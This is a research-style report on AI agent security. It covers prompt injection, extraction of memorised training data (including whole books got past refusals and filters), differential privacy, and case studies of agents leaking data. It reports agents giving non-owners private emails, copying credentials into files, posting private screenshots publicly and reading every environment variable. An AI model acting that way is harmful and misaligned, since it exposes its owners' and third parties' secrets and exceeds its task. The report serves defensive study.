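# Data leakage, identity spoofing, phishing and malware: the security risks of AI agents and their controls

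## What is an AI agent, and which security risks are at issue?

An AI agent is a language model that takes several steps towards a goal, using tools such as email, files, a web browser or a command line. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce more text. Through the tools, that text can send a message, delete a file or make a payment. An agent acts on behalf of a person or organisation, its owner, often through the owner's accounts.

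This report covers four security risks of AI agents and the models inside them. Data leakage is the exposure of private information to someone who should not have it. Identity spoofing means presenting a false identity to a person, an agent or a computer system. Phishing uses deceptive messages to get someone to reveal a secret, open a link or run a file. Malware is software written to harm, spy on or take over a computer. All four risks existed before language models, so it matters how the models have changed each one.

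Agents of this kind became a mass-market product in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, introduced its Dots in September for personal subscribers paying at least $100 a month, and opened them to its $20 plan on 2 December. According to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, each Dot has its own cloud computer, so it keeps working after the owner closes the app. The owner can connect an inbox and let the Dot fill in website logins from a password manager. In the United States it can also pay from a wallet, though the owner still approves every purchase. OpenAI plans to give each Dot its own email address, and Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reported a new screen on which owners can watch, stop or redirect background work. Meta's rival agent, Muse, is free where available. It can send emails, book trips and make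 purchases, according to Lacsina, in *Meta’s new AI can read your emails, spend your money*.

### The agent loop

The model inside an agent, like the model inside a chatbot, receives text and produces text. The text it receives is its context, which contains the developer's standing instructions, the owner's request, descriptions of the available tools, and any messages, documents and stored notes the surrounding software has added. The model produces either an answer or a tool call, which is a short structured request that names a tool and fills in the details, such as searching the inbox for a certain shop. Ordinary software carries out the call, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or the software pauses to wait for the owner.

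*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes agents as choosing their tools while they run and calling the model repeatedly, with earlier outputs guiding later actions. This repetition is what makes a system an agent. Because no programmer writes out the sequence of actions in advance, agents are useful for tasks nobody foresaw, but nobody can check the whole sequence beforehand.

However, the model only produces a request to use the inbox. Separate software, which holds the password or access token, carries out the request. A developer can make this software refuse a request or hold it for approval, whatever text the model has produced.

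### An email assistant runs an errand

OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* contains a harmless errand that suits an email assistant. The owner bought a television a few weeks ago, the shop now sells it for $300 less, and the agent looks up the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the owner approves. In a typical design, the steps might run like this:

1. The software assembles the first context: the developer's instructions, the list of tools, the owner's standing request to watch for price drops, and a note from an earlier session that the owner prefers refunds to store credit.
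2. The model calls for a search of the inbox. The software returns the receipt, and with it the order number, the price, the owner's home address and the last digits of a payment card.
3. The model calls for the product's page on the shop's website, which shows the lower price, and then for the page with the price-match policy.
4. The model drafts an email asking for the difference. The software shows the draft to the owner, who approves it, and then sends it.
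5. The shop's reply reaches the inbox the next day. The model reads it, reports to the owner that the refund is coming, and saves a note about the shop for next time.

At every step the model receives everything gathered so far, so the home address from step 2 is still in the context when the model writes to the shop in step 4. The shop needs the order number but may not need the address. The address stays out of the email only if the model leaves it out or the owner, glancing at the draft, notices it and removes it.

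Data enters this errand from the developer, the owner, the agent's own notes, the inbox and the web. The developer and the owner are entitled to direct the agent, but anyone who knows the owner's email address can put text into the inbox, and the shop controls the text on its own pages. The data may also be stored in more places than the owner expects. The receipt stays in the context during the errand, a note about it may remain in memory afterwards, and copies can remain in files on the agent's computer or in the provider's logs. Data leaves most obviously through the email to the shop, but a web search also sends its search terms to another company, and a login sends a credential, a secret or cryptographic proof that a system accepts as evidence of identity.

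Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, give a longer list of places from which private data can leak, including the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the context, the document stores that an application searches, logs, usage data, memories and the results of tool calls. Each place needs its own protection. They point out that stopping a model from memorising its training data does not restrict an assistant that can open too many folders, and that access rules on a document store do not protect a password that a developer has pasted into the standing instructions. They conclude that privacy depends on the whole application and should be tested from end to end. A provider's assurance about one part, such as a promise not to train on customers' emails, does not cover the others.

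### What an agent has that a chatbot lacks

A plain chatbot can give bad advice or produce offensive text, but a person has to act on the output before anything else happens. An agent already holds delegated authority, which is some power to act in its owner's name. To the shop's computers, a request from the assistant may look exactly like one from the customer. Natanzi and Tang observe that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent with permission to change a database. The harm an error does therefore depends heavily on the permissions people set, and only partly on the quality of the model. OpenAI's design reflects this. According to its *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), owners choose which apps to connect and define what a Dot may do on its own, and there is a separate check before a Dot acts.

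Agents with ongoing duties also depend on memory, whereas only some chatbots keep notes on their users. Sotiropoulos distinguishes the short-term context from long-term stores such as summaries, saved outputs and searchable documents. He also notes an industry drive to adapt agents by changing what they remember instead of retraining the model. This is cheaper, but it shifts the risk of bad data from training to memory. Developers can inspect training data before they use it, but an agent's memory fills up while it works, partly with material written by strangers, and a false entry can affect its answers weeks later.

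A leak from an agent's memory can also harm people who do not use the agent. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, pointed to friends, relatives and contacts whose details are stored there although they never signed up. They cannot change the agent's settings, and many will not know that it exists.

The last difference is that agents read untrusted material. A chatbot without web access or file uploads reads only what its user types, while the email assistant reads whatever arrives. It receives instructions and information in the same form, as text in one context. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls the failure to keep commands apart from content "instruction boundary collapse". Attackers exploit this failure through prompt injection, which means placing text in what an agent reads so that the model treats it as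 an instruction.

These differences are more dangerous in combination. An agent that reads strangers' emails but can only write summaries for its owner can do little damage. If it also has a long memory, a browser and the power to send mail, a single misreading early in a task can carry through to the end. Xu and colleagues similarly argue that older defences fail because persistent context and multi-step tool use create more ways for hostile text to enter and private data to leak, and can turn a small compromise into the failure of a whole run.

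### Agents that fail their owners and agents that serve wrongdoers

The four risks fall into two groups, according to who is harmed and who is at fault. In the first group, an agent fails its owner. It may leak the owner's data or obey a stranger who poses as the owner. The owner is the main victim, sometimes along with the people whose messages are in the inbox. Harm can occur without an attacker; for example, the email assistant could attach the wrong file to the refund request. When there is an attacker, the attack works because of a weakness in the agent or its settings.

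In the other group of risks, a malicious user has an agent, or a model without tools, imitate someone's voice or writing, compose phishing messages or write malware. The victim is a third party who may never have used AI. The user is at fault, though one can reasonably argue that a company shares the blame if its model helps too readily.

Identity spoofing appears in both groups. If a stranger convinces the email assistant that he is its owner, the agent needs a better way to check who is giving it orders. But a fraudster can also use AI to sound like a company's finance director and deceive an employee, and improving the employee's own email assistant may not prevent this.

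The groups need different controls because they involve owners with opposite interests. An honest owner, like the developer, wants the agent to behave, and will accept least privilege (giving a program only the access its present task needs) and read a draft before approving it. These measures do nothing against an owner who is a wrongdoer, because he grants whatever access the job requires and approves every message himself. The company that runs the model can instead train it to refuse, screen requests with a misuse classifier (a separate model that checks requests or answers for prohibited use) and close accounts. The intended victims can use mail filters, call back to confirm a request, and run software that detects malware. If the wrongdoer uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, the company can no longer watch requests or close an account,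 so protection depends mostly on the victims' defences.

These risks also require different kinds of evidence. Researchers can count how often an agent leaks data under given conditions. For phishing and malware, they need to measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with AI than without it. A count of successful attacks is not enough because people managed both without AI.

Xu and colleagues organise their survey around a similar distinction, between the security of agents themselves and the use of agents in cybersecurity, although the second half covers defenders as well as attackers. They stress that each half affects the other, and some cases belong to both. If an outsider takes control of the email assistant and has it send phishing messages to everyone in the address book, the agent is failing its owner while serving a wrongdoer. Least privilege and approval would still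 help, because the owner never wanted those messages sent.

### How the OWASP lists classify the risks

Security professionals often take their vocabulary from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of the ten most serious risks in various kinds of software, including AI agents and applications built on language models. OWASP (2025) released its first list for agents in December 2025, with input from more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies. It updated its older list for language-model applications in August 2026, and OWASP (2026) reported that this edition drew on thousands of real incidents as well as expert opinion. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the updated ranking.

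| No. | Language-model applications (2026) | Agents (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Agent goal hijack |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Tool misuse and exploitation |
| 3 | Excessive agency | Identity and privilege abuse |
| 4 | Supply chain | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Unexpected code execution |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Memory and context poisoning |
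| 7 | Misinformation | Insecure inter-agent communication |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Cascading failures |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Human-agent trust exploitation |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Rogue agents |

A risk can rank high even if few cases are known. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, prompt injection would drop out of the top ten if OWASP ranked by recorded incidents alone. OWASP says this is because companies work hard to block it, so few clean cases reach a public database. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if attackers seldom tried it or victims failed to recognise it. The evidence for ranking sensitive information disclosure second is stronger, because the practitioners' ranking and the incident record agree closely. Excessive agency, which means giving a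 system more functions, permissions or independence than it needs, rose from sixth place to third.

Data leakage has its own entry on the first list, and several other entries describe ways it can happen. Hidden context exposure, for example, covers the disclosure of a developer's standing instructions, in which OWASP advises against keeping any credentials. Neither list has a separate entry for a person who falsely tells an agent that he is its owner. On the agents' list, identity and privilege abuse is mostly about agents that inherit or pass on more access than they should, and insecure inter-agent communication is about forged messages between agents.

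Neither list has a category for impersonation, phishing or malware written to order, because both are meant for people who want to protect the applications they build and run. Some of the category names can suggest otherwise. "Human-agent trust exploitation" refers to attackers who exploit a user's trust in the user's own agent, for instance to get a fraudulent payment approved. "Unexpected code execution" refers to harmful code that an agent produces or runs because someone has tampered with its input, not to malware that a user requests.

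## Can a model give away its training data?

The model behind an AI agent can reproduce some of its training text word for word. Storing particular passages in a form the model can reproduce is called memorisation, and getting the model to output them is called extraction. Extracted passages come from the model's weights, which are the same for every user, so they can leak even when an agent has almost no permission to access its owner's data.

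Models memorise only part of their training data. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that they memorise between 0.1% and 10% of training sequences. This hundredfold range is too wide to be very useful, and much recent research is about how to measure memorisation properly.

### Why models memorise

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the token that came next in the text more probable. Over billions of passages, the model mostly learns grammar, facts and style. But when a passage appears hundreds of times, the program adjusts the weights toward the same wording each time, and eventually the model gives that exact wording a high probability.

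In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) searched the complete training data of three open models for text the models had produced. When a model copied a long passage, its opening usually occurred many times in the data. In one English collection, the median was 10 to 149 copies, depending on the model and the prompt. Model size also matters. In *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained one kind of model at three sizes, the largest with 1.1 billion weights, and recovered more email addresses from the larger versions.

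Models memorize rare strings for a different reason. Grammar helps predict the end of a common sentence, but no general rule predicts the next digit of a phone number, so training can reduce the error on that digit only by fitting the weights to that particular number. A model can sometimes memorize a passage that appears only once. When Barmina and colleagues ran an open model called Comma without any prompt, 6.6% of its outputs contained at least 50 tokens in a row from a passage that occurs only once in its training data. They searched for exact copies, so some of those passages may have had near-copies elsewhere in the data.

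### The standard test and what it misses

In the standard test, a researcher takes 100 tokens from a known training passage, shows the model the first 50 and checks whether it produces the other 50 exactly. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the most common method both in research and in companies' own release reports. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words, as the accepted minimum length. Each extra word multiplies the ways the passage could have continued, so coincidence soon stops being a reasonable explanation for an exact match.

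The method grew out of earlier research. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of training passages from language models, some containing personal details. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues extracted training text from ChatGPT, and the longest verbatim passage was a little over 4,000 characters. Both teams showed that extraction was possible, but their figures come from models that companies replaced long ago.

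Output that matches training text is weak evidence of memorisation if the model could have guessed the words. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model, with 5,000 passages from articles dated after its training ended. When the model had to produce only 10 tokens, it matched 7.5% of the training passages, but also about 1.8% of the later ones. About a quarter of the apparent memorisation was therefore good guessing. With 50 tokens, the model matched 0.74% of the training passages and only one later passage, which turned out to contain text from the training data. These results support the 50-token rule, but studies that count much shorter matches need a comparison with unseen text.

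The test also undercounts because it checks only the most probable continuation. Cooper and colleagues calculated the probability of each 50-token ending and used the unseen passages to decide what counted as suspiciously high. This raised their estimate of memorised passages to 2.64%.

Much of this memorised text cannot practically be extracted. If a passage has probability p of appearing in one attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 10⁻²¹, a 95% chance takes about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which at a thousand a second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Such a passage can still count as memorised, because its probability can be far higher than any the same model gives to comparable unseen prose. By this measure Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was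 extractable word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. The memorised share may matter to a court, but people whose details are in the training data should care more about the extractable share.

The test is also limited because it gives the model half of the passage, which ordinary users seldom do. Barmina and colleagues found copied runs of 50 tokens or more in 9.0% to 13.6% of outputs when they prompted models with the beginnings of training documents, but in under 1% when they used everyday sentences. With no prompt, the share ranged from 1.9% to 41.4%, depending on the model and the data, though most of the copied text was software licences, code and templates. All of these were base models, which have not had the further training that turns a model into an assistant, so these rates may not apply to commercial chatbots.

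### Whole books from commercial models

Companies train their commercial models to refuse requests for long copyrighted passages, and many also filter the output. In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tested these safeguards on four such models using thirteen books, eleven of them in copyright in the United States. To avoid counting coincidences, they accepted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, in the right order. The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were as follows:

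| Model | Share of the book extracted | Longest near-exact passage | Cost of the main run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced nearly all of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most of the other attempts recovered 10% of a book or less, but even the 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* recovered from Grok 3 came to about 3,700 words. The attempt failed on all four models for a novel published in July 2025, after their training, as expected if they had memorized the other text.

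The researchers used different settings for each model and mostly reported the best run, so the table does not rank the companies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, and GPT-4.1 refused again after the first chapter. The figures show what a determined person could extract from models of that generation, not what a user would come across by accident. The team also chose mostly books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised heavily, and famous books exist online in many copies, so the study provides little information about obscure books or private letters. It is strong evidence that commercial models can memorise whole books and that safeguards did not reliably prevent their extraction.

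Claims about books have become evidence in lawsuits. Cooper, a co-author of the study, wrote the September 2026 paper on misconceptions because people preparing such suits kept asking about another paper, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*. Cooper distinguishes memorisation, which concerns a model's weights, from extraction, which concerns its output. The technical results alone do not settle the separate question of whether the output could replace buying the book. Extracting an imperfect copy of *Harry Potter* cost about $120, which is more than the book costs in a shop.

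*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported that some models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. According to Cooper, that figure counts matches as short as five words, pooled from 100 outputs per excerpt, and the prompts already contained names, events and phrases from the passage. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the reported coverage was between 20% and 51%, although no single output contained more than 20 consecutive words of its excerpt. The paper also doesn't compare these results with results for books published after the models were trained. Cooper accepts that the longer matches, some of them hundreds of words, are genuine extraction. Cooper helped develop competing measures and so is not neutral, but the missing comparison is still a serious fault.

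### Alignment data from open models

Exact matching can also miss a leak entirely. After general training, developers use smaller, carefully chosen sets of questions and answers to teach a model to follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests or solve maths problems. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) calls these sets alignment data. They are expensive to produce, and most companies keep them secret.

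The team generated a million samples from OLMo 2 13B and searched its public training data for the closest match to each. In one case, the model had reproduced a multiple-choice arithmetic problem with the same question, answer and explanation but different wrong options. Comparing the characters gave a similarity of 0.70, below the usual threshold of 0.9, so the standard approach would have recorded no memorisation. A model trained to compare meaning gave a similarity of 0.99. The team estimates that character matching undercounts this kind of extraction at least tenfold.

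The researchers also recovered exact questions from a model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers rather than imitating a text. They had not expected this and could not explain it. They then trained a new model on about 930,000 extracted examples. It scored about as well as a model trained on the original data on most tests, but worse on following instructions (50% against 66%).

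The retraining result is more convincing because it shows that the extracted material is useful to a competitor, although another model, Gemini 2.5, had filtered and processed it first. The tenfold estimate is less reliable. Barbero and colleagues set their threshold for similarity of meaning by inspecting samples, and a model trained on thousands of similar arithmetic problems may well write one that closely resembles a problem it never saw. Their method works only on open models, and they do not establish how far the risk extends to closed ones.

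### Personal data and secrets

There is less evidence that models give away personal data than text from books. This is partly because a researcher can buy a novel and check the output against it, but needs the training data, or a good substitute, to check a stranger's phone number.

Luo and colleagues avoided this problem by training models on the Enron emails, a public collection of messages from the failed energy company. The models went through the emails only once. The researchers then took 3,000 passages containing an email address and 3,000 containing a phone number, gave each model the 100 tokens before the address or number, and calculated whether it had at least a 50% chance of reproducing the address or number exactly within 10,000 attempts. A conventional model with 1.1 billion weights met that standard for 213 email addresses (7%) and 5 phone numbers (0.2%). A diffusion model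 of the same size, which fills in blanks in any order instead of writing from left to right, met it for 16 addresses and no phone numbers. A diffusion model with 8 billion weights met it for 179 addresses and 23 phone numbers.

The phone numbers, though few, are better evidence than the email addresses, because a model can often guess an address from a person's name and employer but is very unlikely to guess a correct ten-digit number. The experiment shows that models can leak personal data even after a single training pass over it, though the attacker had the advantage of knowing the exact text before each number and making thousands of attempts. Researchers still lack good measurements of how often today's commercial models disclose a private person's details.

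There is good reason to expect that models memorise some passwords and access keys, based mostly on how memorisation works. These are rare strings, and developers sometimes paste them into code that others copy. But there is little evidence of how many a stranger could extract. Most are much shorter than 50 tokens, so studies that count only long passages will omit a leaked key unless it is inside one.

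### Fine-tuning on private records

Companies fine-tune a model by continuing its training on their own material, such as support tickets, contracts or patient notes. This raises the risk of a leak in several ways. The records are private, whereas much of the general training data was already on the web. The collection is small, so developers often run through it several times, and the same client or patient may appear in many files. Fine-tuning also bypasses access rights, because anyone who can use the model can query weights shaped by files that only a few employees may be allowed to open.

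In *LLM-CEG* (2026), a model trained without privacy protection fitted its training data so closely that the paper describes near-complete memorisation. The paper tested the model with membership inference, an attack that tries to tell whether a particular record was in the training data. Given one record from the training data and one from outside it, the attack would rank the training record higher about 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Membership can be sensitive in itself. If a clinic trained a model only on its patients' notes, confirming that a note was among them would reveal that its subject was a patient.

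Further training on harmless material does not reliably stop a model from reproducing its earlier training data. Barmina and colleagues studied a model made by training Comma on another 30 billion tokens, two-thirds of them Danish. The share of outputs containing long passages copied from the original English data fell only from 13.6% to 11.4%. The remaining third of the tokens came from the original collection, which probably slowed the forgetting, but a company that keeps training a model on its own records would be in much the same position.

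### Cleaning the data and filtering the output

Removing duplicates is the cheapest control and addresses the best-known cause of memorisation, which is repetition in the training data. It cannot protect a passage that appears only once, and near-copies with small differences are hard to find. Software can also remove personal data before training. It easily finds email addresses and phone numbers because they have a regular format, but a sentence about a neighbour's illness is harder to detect. Google filtered certain personal information out of the training data for its Gemma models, but every version trained in the ordinary way still showed some memorisation in Google's tests, though newer versions showed less.

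An output filter compares what the model writes with protected text and blocks matches. Unlike a misuse classifier, it looks only for copying. Such filters stop accidental copying of well-known text, but a slightly reworded passage can get past one that compares characters, as the arithmetic problem would have. Ahmed and colleagues encountered filters of this kind and still extracted most of a book. A filter for personal data must either hold a list of the private details it protects or block everything that resembles them, including a restaurant's phone number. With an open-weight model, the user can leave the filter out.

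### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the only one of these controls that comes with a mathematical guarantee. It limits how much any single record can affect the trained model. Take two training sets, D and D′, that differ in one record, and let M be the training procedure, which includes some randomness. In the definition given by *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026), M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

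Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Epsilon (ε) limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and delta (δ) is a small extra allowance. With ε = 2, the ratio can be at most e², or about 7.4. If a model trained without a patient's record would have a one-in-a-million chance of producing the patient's phone number, adding the record can raise that chance to at most about 7.4 in a million, plus δ. The protection is weaker for anything easy to guess. A 20% chance could rise to about 89%, because 7.4 times 20% is more than 100% and the only remaining limit is on the opposite result, whose probability can fall from 80% to no less than about 11%. The maximum ratio grows quickly with ε, to nearly 3,000 at ε = 8 and almost 9 million at ε = 16.

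To achieve this, the training program calculates separately how each example would change the weights, reduces any change above a fixed limit to that limit, and adds random noise at every step. The guarantee then covers any later use of the model, including attacks not yet invented.

Google trained VaultGemma, an open-weight model with one billion weights, in this way from the start. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report ε of at most 2 and δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. They ran the standard test on about a million training samples and detected no memorisation, even when they counted copies with up to 10% of the text changed. They argue that private fine-tuning alone would give a false sense of security, since it protects the company's records but not what the model had already memorised.

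The guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, not to a person or a fact. Some documents could enter VaultGemma's training data up to seven times, and each copy counted as a separate sequence. The permitted ratio is 7.4 for one sequence and multiplies with each copy, so for a passage in seven sequences it is 7.4 to the seventh power, or about 1.2 million. Removing duplicates is therefore still necessary with differential privacy.

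### What private training costs

The noise that hides a single record also makes it harder to learn from the data. These are VaultGemma's scores on three standard tests, next to those of a similar Google model without privacy protection and of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
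| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues put the loss at roughly five years of progress. A later study, *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026), suggests that part of this loss appears as false claims, because VaultGemma, the private model, tended to invent facts it had failed to learn instead of leaving them out. The researchers had models write encyclopedia articles and used a fact-checking program to count the claims that the real articles supported. On science topics, the real articles supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims and 50.4% of Gemma 3 1B's. VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2, whose training ended before those articles were written.

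Private fine-tuning had a similar effect. The team fine-tuned GPT-J, an older open model, on articles about AI that were newer than its original training data. Without privacy protection, the share of supported claims rose from 32.9% to 37.7%. With ε = 16 it reached 33.8%, and with ε = 8 it was 31.6%, no better than before. Human annotators who checked a sample also found more unsupported claims from the private model. In a separate experiment, a small model learned none of the invented facts in its training data at ε = 13 or below, even after 900 repetitions.

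In *LLM-CEG*, the private models predicted general text better than the unprotected one, which seems to contradict this. The unprotected model had fitted its training data so closely that a little noise probably helped. The two results are compatible, because Ramesh and colleagues found that a private model can predict text better and still get more facts wrong. For a company that wants its model to know its clients' contracts, the number of correct facts is the measure that matters.

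One problem with private training is that it protects every record alike. It treats a detail that appears once the same way whether it is a patient's diagnosis or the clinic's new opening hours. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* notes that private training defends against someone who holds the weights, while users of a hosted model see only its output. A company that never releases its weights may therefore be using more protection than it needs, but the developer of an open-weight model needs that protection because anyone can download the weights.

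For most private records, the simpler control is to keep them out of training. A company can leave them in a database and have ordinary software fetch only what the current user is allowed to read, although fetched records still enter the agent's context and can leak from there. Developers can also search training data for passwords and keys and delete them. If they miss one, changing it makes the memorised copy useless, but a diagnosis can't be changed like a password.

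## How do agents disclose private data by mistake or on request?

Agents often leak private data from their context without being tricked. An agent may open far more files than it needs or post a picture where strangers can see it, and sometimes it gives private emails to a person who asks for them.

### Reading more than the task needs

Coding agents read many files because it is not clear in advance which ones matter. Developers often keep credentials in configuration files or in environment variables, which are settings that the operating system passes to programs. An agent that reads these while fixing a bug brings working passwords into its context. If the model runs on a provider's servers, this also sends the passwords to another company.

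In an extreme case described by Sonar, which sells code-checking software, a security researcher recorded the network traffic of Grok Build, xAI's coding agent, and found it uploading developers' entire code repositories to cloud storage. The traffic contained unaltered copies of a dummy key and a database password that had been planted in a settings file to detect copying. The surrounding software was probably designed to upload whole repositories, in which case a more careful model would not have helped.

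In November 2026, *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on a coding assistant that could not find a configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all the variables on the computer and exposed live passwords. The assistant later admitted the leak, but this is weak evidence because a model can write a plausible account of events that never happened. It is more telling that the assistant repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions, which Udinmwen blames on a lack of institutional memory. A warning given in one session has no effect in the next unless someone saves it and the agent follows it.

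### Copying secrets into files

Once a secret is in an agent's context, the agent can copy it into anything it writes. Knostic, a security company, reports that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, put a key for Google's Gemini into a test file and uploaded the file to a project. The key belonged to Knostic's chief executive, Gadi Evron, who was using the agent in an isolated test environment. The mistake is easy to overlook because such a test may well need a key to run.

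The security company Apiiro found the same kind of leak on a larger scale, with a different cause. Claude Code asks its owner before it runs certain commands and offers a "Don't ask again" option. Choosing that option saves the command, including any password in it, to a settings file. Many of these files ended up in public repositories on GitHub, a website where developers store and share code. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026), Apiiro found 2,539 credentials in 1,994 public repositories. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) gives 1,122 secrets in the local settings files and 1,160 elsewhere, including old versions of projects and saved chats. Those add up to 2,282, so the two outlets probably counted differently.

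Ordinary software, not the model, stored the password as part of a safety feature. An owner who approved a command had little reason to suspect that doing so would also save a permanent copy of the password in it.

### PixelLeak

Secrets can also leak in pictures, which most scanning tools cannot read. In Glow's *PixelLeak* (29 September 2026), Yoni Gottesman and Noam Kesten report finding more than 13,000 internal images publicly available on GitHub, from developers at over 300 organisations.

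Coding agents leaked screenshots after developers asked them to change the look of a page and attach before-and-after images for colleagues to review. People can attach images to a private review through GitHub's website, but the agents used a command line, which had no such function. They put the screenshots in a public repository instead, where anyone could see them.

Gottesman and Kesten reproduced this with Claude Code, running Opus 5, and a private copy of the game Minesweeper. The agent created a new public repository for two screenshots. In its written reasoning, it noted that the project was private and that GitHub would not display images from a private repository to the reviewers. It then looked for a way to show reviewers the images without adding extra files to the project, but did not list keeping the images private as a requirement.

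Some of the real leaks were serious. An agent at a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees published a utility company's billing records from the developer's personal GitHub account, where the manufacturer's security team did not notice them. In 93% of cases, the images were in a repository under an employee's own username, so a company that checked only its official account would have missed them.

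Glow sells security products, and its total includes harmless layout pictures as well as customer records. Developers at about a third of the organisations used a small public tool for posting screenshots. Some may have chosen it themselves, though at several large companies the agents found it. The total is therefore a poor measure of how often agents make this mistake, but the laboratory test makes the explanation convincing.

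### Outsiders who ask

An agent that answers messages may also give private data to someone who has no right to it. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a live test in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to break six agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software for personal agents. Each had its own virtual machine, with files, a memory and a command line. Most of the conversation took place on the chat service Discord, where people other than an agent's owner could also write to it. Four agents used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

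The second case study tested whether agents obey people who are not their owners. They mostly did, listing and transferring files for anyone whose request did not look harmful. One researcher told an agent called Ash that a technical fault had lost an email and that he was running out of time. Ash gave him a file listing the sender, subject and internal number of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. When he asked for the contents, Ash returned the text of nine emails unrelated to him. Another agent, Doug, refused to arrange a meeting with its owner but revealed the owner's private email address.

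For the third case study, the team set up an agent called Jarvis for a fictional owner and planted a social security number, a bank account number and medical details in his emails. Jarvis refused when a non-owner asked directly for the social security number, but disclosed everything when asked for the whole email. The paper's summary describes this as forwarding, while in the detailed account Jarvis returned the text in a chat. The requested email was only a short reply from a shop, but Jarvis included the owner's earlier message to explain the reply. When asked to check its work, it listed 18 conversations, including one containing another person's secret.

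The same researcher obtained the emails from both Ash and Jarvis. He did not claim to own either agent, although researchers tried that in other cases from the same study. Jarvis apparently checked the wording of the request but not the contents of its own answer. A person who knows an email contains a social security number would usually realize that sending the email also discloses the number.

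Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures can happen, for which one example is enough. They did not measure how often such failures happen. They tested only six agents on two models, selected the cases they described and did not record every failed attempt. They also gave the agents unrestricted command-line access and, as they acknowledge, ignored OpenClaw's advice to keep untrusted people away from an agent's chat channels. The results are therefore less representative of a careful owner's set-up, although even a careful owner cannot stop strangers from writing to an agent that answers email.

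### Contextual integrity

Jarvis treated the social security number as secret but the email around it as ordinary. Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity offers a better way to judge what is private. In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) summarise it as the view that information should move according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. Those norms depend on the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the terms on which it was shared, such as in confidence. *Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example of medical data, which a patient may properly share with a doctor but would not expect a bank's loan officer to see.

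On this view, a ban on named types of data blocks proper uses, since an accountant filing the owner's taxes needs the social security number. It also allows improper uses that involve no banned data, such as telling the owner's manager about a job interview in the calendar. In another case study by Shapira and colleagues, Ash agreed to keep a researcher's made-up password secret, then revealed on a channel open to others that there was a secret. A password filter would not have blocked this disclosure because it did not include the password.

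An agent that logs in to an account for its owner has to send the password to that account's site, but it can also send private data to a site that has no use for it. In Okta's *Phishing the agent* (2026), a form on a mock website asked for an email address, and an agent supplied the address along with a password and two access keys. The form had a plausible use for the address but none for the password or keys. This was a single demonstration on an "uncensored" model, so it is weak evidence about commercial agents.

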